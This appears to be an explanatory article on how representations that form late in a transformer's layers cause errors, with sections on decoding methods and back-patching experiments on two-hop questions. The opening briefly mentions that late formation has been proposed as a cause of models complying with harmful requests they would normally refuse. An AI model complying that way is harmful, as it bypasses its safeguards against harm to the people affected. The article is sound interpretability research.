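# Late-forming representations in language models as a cause of capability and safety failures

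## How information moves through a transformer, and when it arrives too late

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most AI language models, processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Late formation occurs when useful information, such as the intended meaning of an ambiguous word, appears only after the layer at which other parts of the computation needed it. The model then produces its output as if it lacked the information, even though the information is present inside it. Researchers have proposed late formation as a cause of ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to questions that join two facts the model can state separately, and of safety failures, in which a model complies with a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

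Part of the explanation lies in the transformer architecture, so it applies widely. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) says it underlies nearly all frontier AI systems.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Each token occupies one position in the input. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and each layer then revises the vector at every position. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token,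 appends it to the text and starts again. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Each layer has an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. To update a position, it assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their hidden states. Researchers say that the position "reads from" the others. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP sublayer is a small network that processes each position separately. Many researchers think of it as a memory, in which a pattern in the hidden state retrieves associated information. Both sublayers add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information added by one layer generally remains available to later layers.

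In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, slightly simplified, the hidden state of position *i* after layer *ℓ* is

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

The attention output a(i, ℓ) depends on h(1, ℓ−1) through h(i, ℓ−1). The MLP output m(i, ℓ) depends on h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ), which is the position's state from the previous layer plus the attention output from the current one.

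### The routing rule

The index ℓ−1 means that attention in each layer uses the hidden states from the layer before, so attention in layer 21 uses the output of layer 20. Suppose the vector at the word "bank" first represents the sense "edge of a river" after layer 20. Attention in layers 1 to 20 has already run on earlier versions of that vector, which lacked the river sense. Layer 21 is therefore the first layer in which another position can receive that information. Only later positions can do so, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

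In general, information held at position *i* after layer *ℓ* can affect a later position only at layer *ℓ*+1 or above, and every further move from one position to another takes at least one more layer. Information can therefore travel at most L steps in one pass through a transformer with L layers, a bound given by He, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer input adds positions but no layers, so it doesn't raise this limit.

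The restriction also holds while a model is generating text. By the time the model processes a new token, it has finished every layer for the earlier ones, but layer 5 at the new position still reads only their layer 4 states. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out this limitation and the reason for it in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. Training is fast because the model computes all the positions of a text in parallel, one layer at a time. If the bottom layer at each position needed the top layer of the position before, training would have to go token by token. A representation is therefore "late" if it forms high in the stack of layers, regardless of when it was computed.

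Information in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the tokens the model writes, which become part of its input. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate that one token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. Anything else in the top hidden state stays at the top. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought, send information back this way repeatedly.

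### How a model recalls a fact

The routing rule limits the routes information can take in a single pass, but researchers have to run experiments to find out which of those routes a trained model uses. They have studied the recall of simple facts most closely.

Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times. In the clean run, they recorded all the hidden states. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the last run, they added the same noise but restored a single hidden state from the clean run, at one position and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carries information the answer depends on. Replacing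 an internal value with one from another run to see whether the output changes is called activation patching.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state helped in two places. One was the final position in the last layers, as expected, since the model's output is read from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring only the state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. There, the MLP sublayers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the final position. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the final position.

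In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves between the two sites. They used attention knockout, which sets the attention weight between chosen positions to zero in chosen layers. Only attention carries information between positions, so if blocking it makes the answer less probable, the model was using information that passed between those positions. In GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, blocking the final position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in lower layers. The final position therefore reads the relation before the subject.

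Meanwhile, the hidden state at the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject. Geva and colleagues took the 50 vocabulary tokens that scored highest under this state and counted how many were associated with the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention sublayers.

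In one experiment that bears directly on timing, they supplied the upper attention layers with the subject's hidden states from early layers, before enrichment was complete. Attention then extracted the right attribute up to 50% less often. The final position was still reading from the right place, but the hidden states there were incomplete.

These methods locate information only roughly. If experimenters cut a connection in one layer, the information may already have crossed in an earlier one, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Patching is similarly imprecise. Hase and colleagues note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that experimenters usually restore several adjacent layers together, ten in one of their illustrations, so a peak in the results marks a group of layers. They also found that one can change a fact by editing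 weights far from where tracing seems to locate it. Showing that an answer depends on a layer therefore does not establish that the fact is stored there.

The component that enriches the subject differs between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier account, but in models based on Qwen the early attention sublayers contributed more than the MLPs. In both groups the enrichment happens early, at the subject's last token, and whether information arrives too late depends on that timing and position.

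### Three ways of being late

If information has to be ready before something else uses it, it can miss its use for more than one reason.

A representation may form too late for later positions to read it. They read from an earlier position within a range of layers called the critical window, and changes made at the earlier position above that window do not reach the answer. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) tested for such a window in Google's Gemma 2, using questions answered by a sentence elsewhere in the prompt. They blocked attention to that sentence five layers at a time, and accuracy changed only when the blocked layers were in the first half of the network. They liken errors from missing the window to race conditions in software, where two processes finish in the wrong order. The architecture allows layer 30 to read what layer 29 produced, but after training,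 the attention heads in layer 30 mostly do not use it.

The layers that hold the relevant knowledge can also lie below the layer where the information needed to retrieve it first appears. An MLP in layer 10 responds to what the hidden state contains at layer 10, so it can't respond to a name that first appears at layer 20. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Hopping Too Late* that this happens with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. They found that the intermediate name typically forms in early layers and the final answer in later ones, and they argued that the later layers may lack facts that the earlier ones hold. This is plausible, but it depends on claims about where a model stores its facts, which are much less well established than the routing rule.

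Finally, even if every layer held every fact, too few layers might remain to carry out a chain of dependent steps. In one task from Fan and colleagues, a model receives a list of 100 moves (forward, turn left, turn right) on a small grid and must say where the walker ends up. A person would update the walker's square and heading after each move. A transformer doing the same must store each update one layer above the last, and it runs out of layers. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a variant whose lower layers could read the higher-layer states of earlier positions reached 100%. On a related task, tracking the values of three variables through a short program, doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised accuracy only from 33.7% to 47.4%. Depth also limited small transformers that He and colleagues trained to multiply sequences of elements from a mathematical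 group, which is like tracking a series of shuffles. When the models did not write out intermediate steps, they handled short sequences but failed on long ones, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. These artificial tasks demand unusually many steps, so they show that a model can run out of layers but not how often this happens in everyday use.

### An invented example

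The three obstacles are easiest to tell apart in a single example. Suppose a model with 32 layers, the depth of several that Biran and colleagues studied, is given the prompt "The capital of the country containing the Atacama Desert is". It must get from the desert to Chile, then from Chile to Santiago. The other numbers below are invented.

In this model, the MLPs in layers 8 to 16 hold the facts about capitals. In layers 14 to 20, the final position, "is", reads from the position of "Desert". Once "Santiago" has reached the final position, the model needs six more layers to make it the most probable next word.

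When the model succeeds, the hidden state at "Desert" holds "Chile" after layer 6. The MLP in layer 10 adds "Santiago". Attention in layer 17 carries "Santiago" to the final position, and the answer is ready after layer 23, with nine layers remaining.

Now suppose distracting text earlier in the prompt keeps "Chile" from forming at "Desert" until after layer 21. By the routing rule, the final position could read it from layer 22 onwards. But the final position stopped reading from "Desert" after layer 20, so "Chile" has no effect on the answer.

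Suppose instead that the critical window extended to layer 24. The final position would then pick up "Chile" at layer 22, but the model still wouldn't produce "Santiago", because the facts about capitals are in layers 8 to 16, which the computation has already passed. The model might well answer "Chile", or name a different city that the rest of the prompt makes likely.

If the model had a second copy of those facts in layer 27, "Santiago" would now appear at the final position after that layer. It would need six more layers, through layer 33, but the model has only 32. If the second copy were in layer 23 instead, the answer would be ready after layer 29.

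A single representation that arrives late can therefore face all three obstacles, and removing one may still leave it blocked by another. An experiment that removes all three at once can't show which of them caused the failure. Back-patching is one such experiment. Copying the "Desert" state from layer 21 into layer 5 of a second run would put "Chile" before the layers that hold facts about capitals and before the critical window, with 27 layers still to go.

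## Finding the layer at which information appears

Researchers who claim that information formed too late have to say when it formed. They report a formation layer, the first layer at which a stated decoder can read the information from a hidden state. A hidden state is an unlabelled list of numbers, and the decoder turns it into words or categories. The choice of decoder matters because two decoders can give formation layers that are many layers apart for the same prompt.

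### Decoding with the model's own output head

The simplest decoder is the one the model already has. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (a step called normalisation), multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same steps to hidden states from the middle of GPT-2. This is the logit lens:

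LogitLens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The result is what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state.

In nostalgebraist's plots, the lowest layers often gave nonsense, higher ones gave words of the right part of speech, and the middle layers were often close to the final prediction. But when a passage used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the lens showed "plasma" at the position that had to predict its second occurrence only in the very last layers. The word was already in the prompt, and at its first occurrence it stayed visible to the lens far up the network. The late appearance marks when the model got the word ready for output, which can be many layers after the word was available at another position.

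The lens can also miss a value entirely. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the lens to 4,401 arithmetic prompts in LLaMA 3.2-3B. The intermediate result became the top token somewhere between layers 16 and 27 in 63.6% of the prompts. In the rest, the model may have skipped the step or held the result in a form the lens can't decode.

The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes information the way the last one does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption can fail badly. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. This bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which expresses how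 far one probability distribution is from another. By the same measure, a small and a large model from the Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens(h, ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ translates the layer's encoding into that of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ adds a fixed shift. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the right answer, so training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

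In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used tuned lenses to follow predictions through four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. When the next word was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions appeared around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. When the answer had three tokens, like "New York City", the first appeared in Pythia around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, since each token makes the next easier to predict. It is therefore normal for a fact to appear two-thirds of the way through a network, and the model may still answer correctly.

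The early layers are harder to interpret. After layer 1 of Pythia, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with 33% of final predictions, and about 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in context. But a lens trained to match the output would also favour common words if the hidden state held little information about that output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a similar effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, almost all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues had tested for bias by training a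 lens in which the most common token received a thousandth of the usual updates, and that token still dominated. The two groups studied different models, so both may be right. Either way, an early tuned-lens reading may reflect word frequencies the lens learned in training more than anything the model has computed from the prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to match the output also makes it bad at finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on a two-step question whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" before 58% depth, and later showed "Mars" and then "red". The researchers' own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

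The Jacobian lens reads a hidden state by its typical effect on what the model writes, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, it describes how a small change to the hidden state at position *t* and layer ℓ would change the hidden state at the last layer L, at the same position or a later one, *t′*. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts:

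J_ℓ = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h, ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ were the identity, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over contexts removes effects specific to any one of them and keeps directions that generally make the model more likely to output a given word.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, shows how much the choice of lens can matter. Its author gave Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens showed "spider" after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. If the critical window had closed at layer 24, this would count as late formation by the logit lens but not by the Jacobian lens. This is a single prompt, but Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens better at recovering known intermediates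 on all six sets of prompts they tried, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions.

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives meaningful readings from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below this band the readings are mostly noise, and above it they turn into the next token. Within the band, intermediate steps can appear in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared first, around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths where the values affected the answer.

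The lower edge of the band could reflect a real change in the model or just the point where the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues tested this without the lens by replacing a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varying the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it closely matched one country or the other. This suggests that the model's processing does change there, at least for ambiguous input. But they leave open whether earlier layers hold content in a form the lens can't read, so a first appearance at layer 38 shows only that the information had formed by then. The lens also works one token at a time, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes it shares with the other two, so it can miss a concept that has no single-token name.

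### Patchscopes

All three lenses replace the rest of the network with something simpler. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) instead use the network itself to decode its hidden states. They run the model on a source prompt and save one hidden state. They then run it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder such as "x". At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and let the model continue the text. The second prompt determines what they learn. With "The largest city in x", they can test whether a city is recoverable from a country's hidden state. With a few examples of names followed by descriptions, they get a description of whatever the hidden state represents.

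Patchscopes, a method that has a model describe a hidden state in words, works in early layers, where lenses mostly fail. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B. After layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. After layers 4 and 5, it described a royal title, and after layer 6, Diana herself. Without any training data, the method also identified a company's chief executive from the company's hidden state in GPT-J 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a trained classifier.

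The drawback is that the second run does some computing of its own. If the hidden state represents only "United States", the model can still look up New York City after the patch, and the original hidden state would wrongly appear to have contained that fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a success shows that the model can get from the hidden state to the fact, but not that the fact was already there. Late formation concerns what the first run had computed by a given layer, so Patchscopes can date a fact too early.

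### Probes, and the gap between decodable and used

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled hidden states. It computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

and training adjusts W and b to make the correct label probable. To find when a model settles on the river sense of "bank", researchers could collect sentences with each sense, train a probe at every layer, and take the first layer at which it classifies new sentences well. The information doesn't have to resemble an output token, so a probe can detect it long before a logit lens does.

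*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested for both in small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could decode how deeply nested each bracket was, even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions the probes found barely changed the models' behaviour.

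Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses the information at a given layer, and the direction of the error can change between layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the positions covering the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A researcher relying on probes alone would have placed the useful information too late in the network.

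Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the Jacobian lens whether the model had to name it, name a famous author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Finding the layer at which "Spanish" appears in this model would therefore locate one representation of the language, which the model uses for only some tasks.

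Identifying which of a probe's features affect the model's behaviour requires an intervention, not just an inspection of the probe's weights. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and switched some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as switching off the features closest to the probe's direction.

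### Correct answers that later layers overwrite

A model can also fail when the right information forms early enough. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks preceded by worked examples with systematically wrong labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative. They used the logit lens to read the model's answer after each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy rose until about layer 13 or 14 whether the examples had correct or wrong labels. In later layers, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones.

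When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, switching off every layer after 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets from 37.4% to 47.7%, which suggests that the later layers cause some of the errors. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the MLPs raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the later layers' effect to heads that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false labels. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between wrong and correct examples, with negligible loss of accuracy when the examples were correct.

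Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall in BLOOM and GPT-Neo with the tuned lens, so the pattern doesn't depend on the logit lens. Its size varies between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, switching off the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point, within the margin of error. Even in GPT-J, where the middle layers were right more often than the final layer, their accuracy of 47.7% was far below the 65.5% the full model reached with correct examples.

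*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) later found overwriting in a simpler task, counting repeated tokens, where an MLP sublayer replaced a correct count with a wrong one. Removing the sublayer responsible for an error did not always fix it. In one test, the wrong answer changed from 8 to 16, and the correct answer, 10, never appeared.

Other errors are present when an answer first forms. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) used 73 sound clips that a model had answered questions about correctly, and replaced the audio with the model's own written captions. When a caption left out the decisive detail, the wrong concept typically became dominant at about the depth where correct answers normally first emerge, and later layers never corrected it. Because that detail was missing from the input, there was no earlier correct answer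 for later layers to overwrite.

### What a claim of late formation needs

All these failures can produce the same wrong answer. To attribute that answer to late formation, researchers need to find the layer at which the information appears, compare matched successes and failures, and show that supplying the information at an earlier layer restores the right answer.

Researchers should identify the layer at which information appears using a method that could have detected it in earlier layers. The logit lens tends to miss information until it is nearly ready for output, so a late result from the lens is weak evidence that the information formed late. The evidence is much stronger if a well-controlled probe also finds nothing until late layers. An early probe result doesn't rule out late formation, since the model may not be able to use the information in that form, but researchers then have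 more to explain.

The comparison matters because difficulty can make an answer both late and wrong. Belrose and colleagues measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which a model's top answer stops changing. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, questions that Pythia 12B had learned later in training tended to have greater prediction depth, with correlations of up to 0.66. Answers could therefore form at later layers in failures than in successes simply because the model knows those facts less well. A fair comparison uses questions of the same type and similar difficulty, and checks that the model can answer each part separately. It also includes successes, because a plot of failures alone can make the model's normal behavior look like a fault. According to *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), earlier research found that a model's confidence develops through the layers in much the same way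 whether its prediction is correct or incorrect.

Back-patching can test whether a model failed because information appeared too late, but researchers often try many pairs of layers and count a success if any pair produces the right answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored their repairs of failed two-step questions this way. With hundreds of attempts per question, some will succeed by chance, so researchers should also patch in hidden states from unrelated prompts, using the same number of attempts, and measure how often this produces the right answer.

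Switching off later layers can also help distinguish late formation from overwriting. If those layers overwrote a correct answer, switching them off should bring it back, as it partly did in GPT-J. If the information first formed in those layers, it should disappear.

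## Two-hop questions and the late intermediate answer

A language model may correctly complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but still fail on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The last prompt is a two-hop question. Its bridge entity is John Lennon, the unnamed intermediate answer that links the song to Yoko Ono. A model that writes only its final answer has to find the bridge entity within a single forward pass, which researchers call latent reasoning because it involves no written steps. Biran and colleagues devised back-patching to test whether latent reasoning fails because the model's representation of the bridge entity forms too late.

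### The questions and the models

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). They joined pairs of facts in which the last item of one is the first item of the other, then used hand-written templates to turn each pair into a phrase.

A model can get such a question right without using a bridge entity. It might name Yoko Ono because she is a famous spouse, or because her name often occurs near "Imagine" in its training text. The researchers therefore gave each model two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

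They tested six open models: LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. For each model they formed two groups of questions. In the correct group, the model correctly answered both the two-hop question and its first hop. In the incorrect group, it correctly answered each hop separately but failed the two-hop question, so ignorance of either fact can't explain the failure. To balance the groups, they limited how many questions could share a type of bridge entity. This left 172 to 656 questions in the correct groups and 202 to 595 in the incorrect ones.

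However, the groups contain different questions, and the researchers did not match them for difficulty. Difficulty alone can make a model both resolve the bridge entity late and answer incorrectly.

### From the song to the spouse

The experiments focus on the hidden states at "Imagine", where the first hop ends, and at "is", the final position in the prompt. Biran and colleagues decoded these states with Patchscopes, inserting each one at every layer of the second prompt and sampling three continuations per layer, for a total of 96 attempts per state in a 32-layer model. They counted the entity as present in a state if any continuation identified it.

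Among the questions the models answered correctly, the bridge entity could be detected at the end of the first hop in 46% to 75% of cases, on average within roughly the first third of the network. The answer could be detected at the final position in 71% to 86% of cases. It appeared there at an average layer of 13.5 to 16.9 in the five smaller models and 30.7 in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B.

To test whether information passed between the two positions, they blocked attention from the final position to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time. They also looked for the bridge entity in the hidden states and sublayer outputs at the final position. At least one of these tests was positive in 78% to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. In the upper layers, MLP sublayers at the final position promoted the predicted word more often than attention sublayers did.

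These results suggest that early layers identify Lennon from "Imagine", middle layers move that information to the position of "is", and upper layers use it to retrieve Ono. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested the last step in *CaKE*. One of their prompts asked for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. They replaced the representation of France at the final position with that of China, which should change the answer to "renminbi". Such replacements had the expected effect in 85% of cases in LLaMA 3 8B Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so the representation of the bridge entity at the final position does affect the answer.

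The order at the final position is less clear. In LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, Biran and colleagues decoded the answer there at an earlier average layer than the bridge entity (30.7 versus 35.2 in LLaMA 3 70B). Each average includes only the questions for which decoding succeeded, so the answer did not necessarily come first within any one question. Still, the averages can't establish a strict sequence.

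### When the bridge entity appears

If late formation causes the failures, the bridge entity should first appear in a later layer on questions the model answers incorrectly. This table gives the share of questions in which Biran and colleagues decoded the entity at the end of the first hop, and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model | Layers | Correct: share | Correct: first layer | Incorrect: share | Incorrect: first layer | Delay |
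|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 | −0.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 | +3.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 | +2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 | +1.3 |

Biran and colleagues concluded that the bridge entity generally appears later in failures. The delay is clear in LLaMA 3 8B, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. Those two models still failed on hundreds of questions whose parts they could answer, so a typical delay at the end of the first hop can't explain two-hop failures in general.

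A late intermediate answer could still explain some of the failures. An average delay of three layers could mean that every bridge entity came three layers late, or that a fifth of them came fifteen layers late and the rest came on time. The averages also leave out the 22% to 59% of failures in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity.

Even in LLaMA 3 8B, a typical delay may be harmless. In failures, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first hop at layer 11.9 on average. In successes, it did not appear at the final position until layer 14.3 on average, so on these averages layer 11.9 was still early enough for it to be read. Biran and colleagues also reported that information tended to leave the first hop earlier in failures, at layer 7.5 on average in this model, than in successes, at layer 10.2. If so, layer 11.9 would be too late. However, they used a looser test for failures,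 counting any change in the generated text when they blocked attention, whereas for successes the block had to destroy the right answer. The looser test would probably detect an effect in more layers, including earlier ones.

In 33% to 65% of failures, Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer from the last position. The second run may have supplied some of these answers itself. In the remaining cases, the model had completed both hops and then lost the answer, which is closer to overwriting than to late formation.

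Yao and colleagues repeated the timing test and divided the failures into occasional and consistent ones. A failure was occasional if the model could complete the same second hop when a different question led to the same bridge entity, and consistent if it never could. At the end of the first hop, the bridge entity appeared only slightly later in consistent failures than in successes. It appeared at layer 8.2 rather than 6.3 in LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, and at layer 5.1 rather than 4.3 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

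The differences at the final position were much larger. In LLaMA 3, Yao and colleagues found the bridge entity there in 68% of successes but only 18% of consistent failures, and it appeared at layer 13.2 on average in the successes and layer 21.1 in the failures. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. A bridge entity that missed the critical window would also be absent from the final position, but a delay of one or two layers at the source seems too small to explain so many absences. Yao and colleagues concluded that in most of these cases the model fails to pass the bridge entity on.

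In LLaMA 3's occasional failures, the bridge entity reached the final position in 60% of cases, at an even earlier layer than in successes, but the answer appeared in only 23%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity's signal was too weak to trigger the second hop.

### Back-patching

Comparing layers can show only that lateness and failure go together. Back-patching intervenes by giving the model its own later hidden state at an earlier layer:

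1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position after a source layer *s*.
2. Run the model again on the same question. At a lower target layer *t*, replace the hidden state at the same position with the saved one.
3. Let the layers above *t* process it as usual, and check the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers with *t* < *s*.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already corrected wrong answers to two-hop questions by moving hidden states, but they had to split each question by hand. Back-patching doesn't require knowing the bridge entity, and back-patching at the final position doesn't require knowing where the first hop ends.

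Biran and colleagues tested back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, separately at the last token of the first hop and at the last token of the prompt. They counted a question as fixed if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 such pairs.

| Model | Possible pairs | Failures fixed at end of first hop | Failures fixed at final position |
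|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

The repair rates, from 32% to 66%, are hard to interpret without a control, because patches that almost never work could in principle produce a rate of about 40%. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the 496 attempts per question were independent, at least one would succeed for 1 − 0.999^496, or 39%, of questions. Real attempts aren't independent, since patches between neighbouring layers have similar effects, and Biran and colleagues didn't measure the true accident rate.

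Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the already correct answers correct. This figure is uninformative for the same reason. A case counted as correct if just one of the hundreds of patches gave the right answer, even if all the others gave a wrong one.

Chance probably doesn't explain all the repairs. LLaMA 2 13B has more layer pairs to try than four of the other models but the lowest repair rates, so the number of attempts doesn't explain most of the difference between models. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the final position mostly moved states from upper layers to lower ones, as one would expect if the lower layers held facts that the upper layers lacked.

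The results at the end of the first hop fit late formation less well. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at this position came mostly from low source layers. Moving a state from one low layer to a lower one gives the model another attempt at the first hop, but does little to help when information formed too late. The repair rate doesn't follow the delay across models either. Back-patching at this position worked best in Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge entity was not late, and fixed only 39% of failures in LLaMA 3 8B, where the delay was largest.

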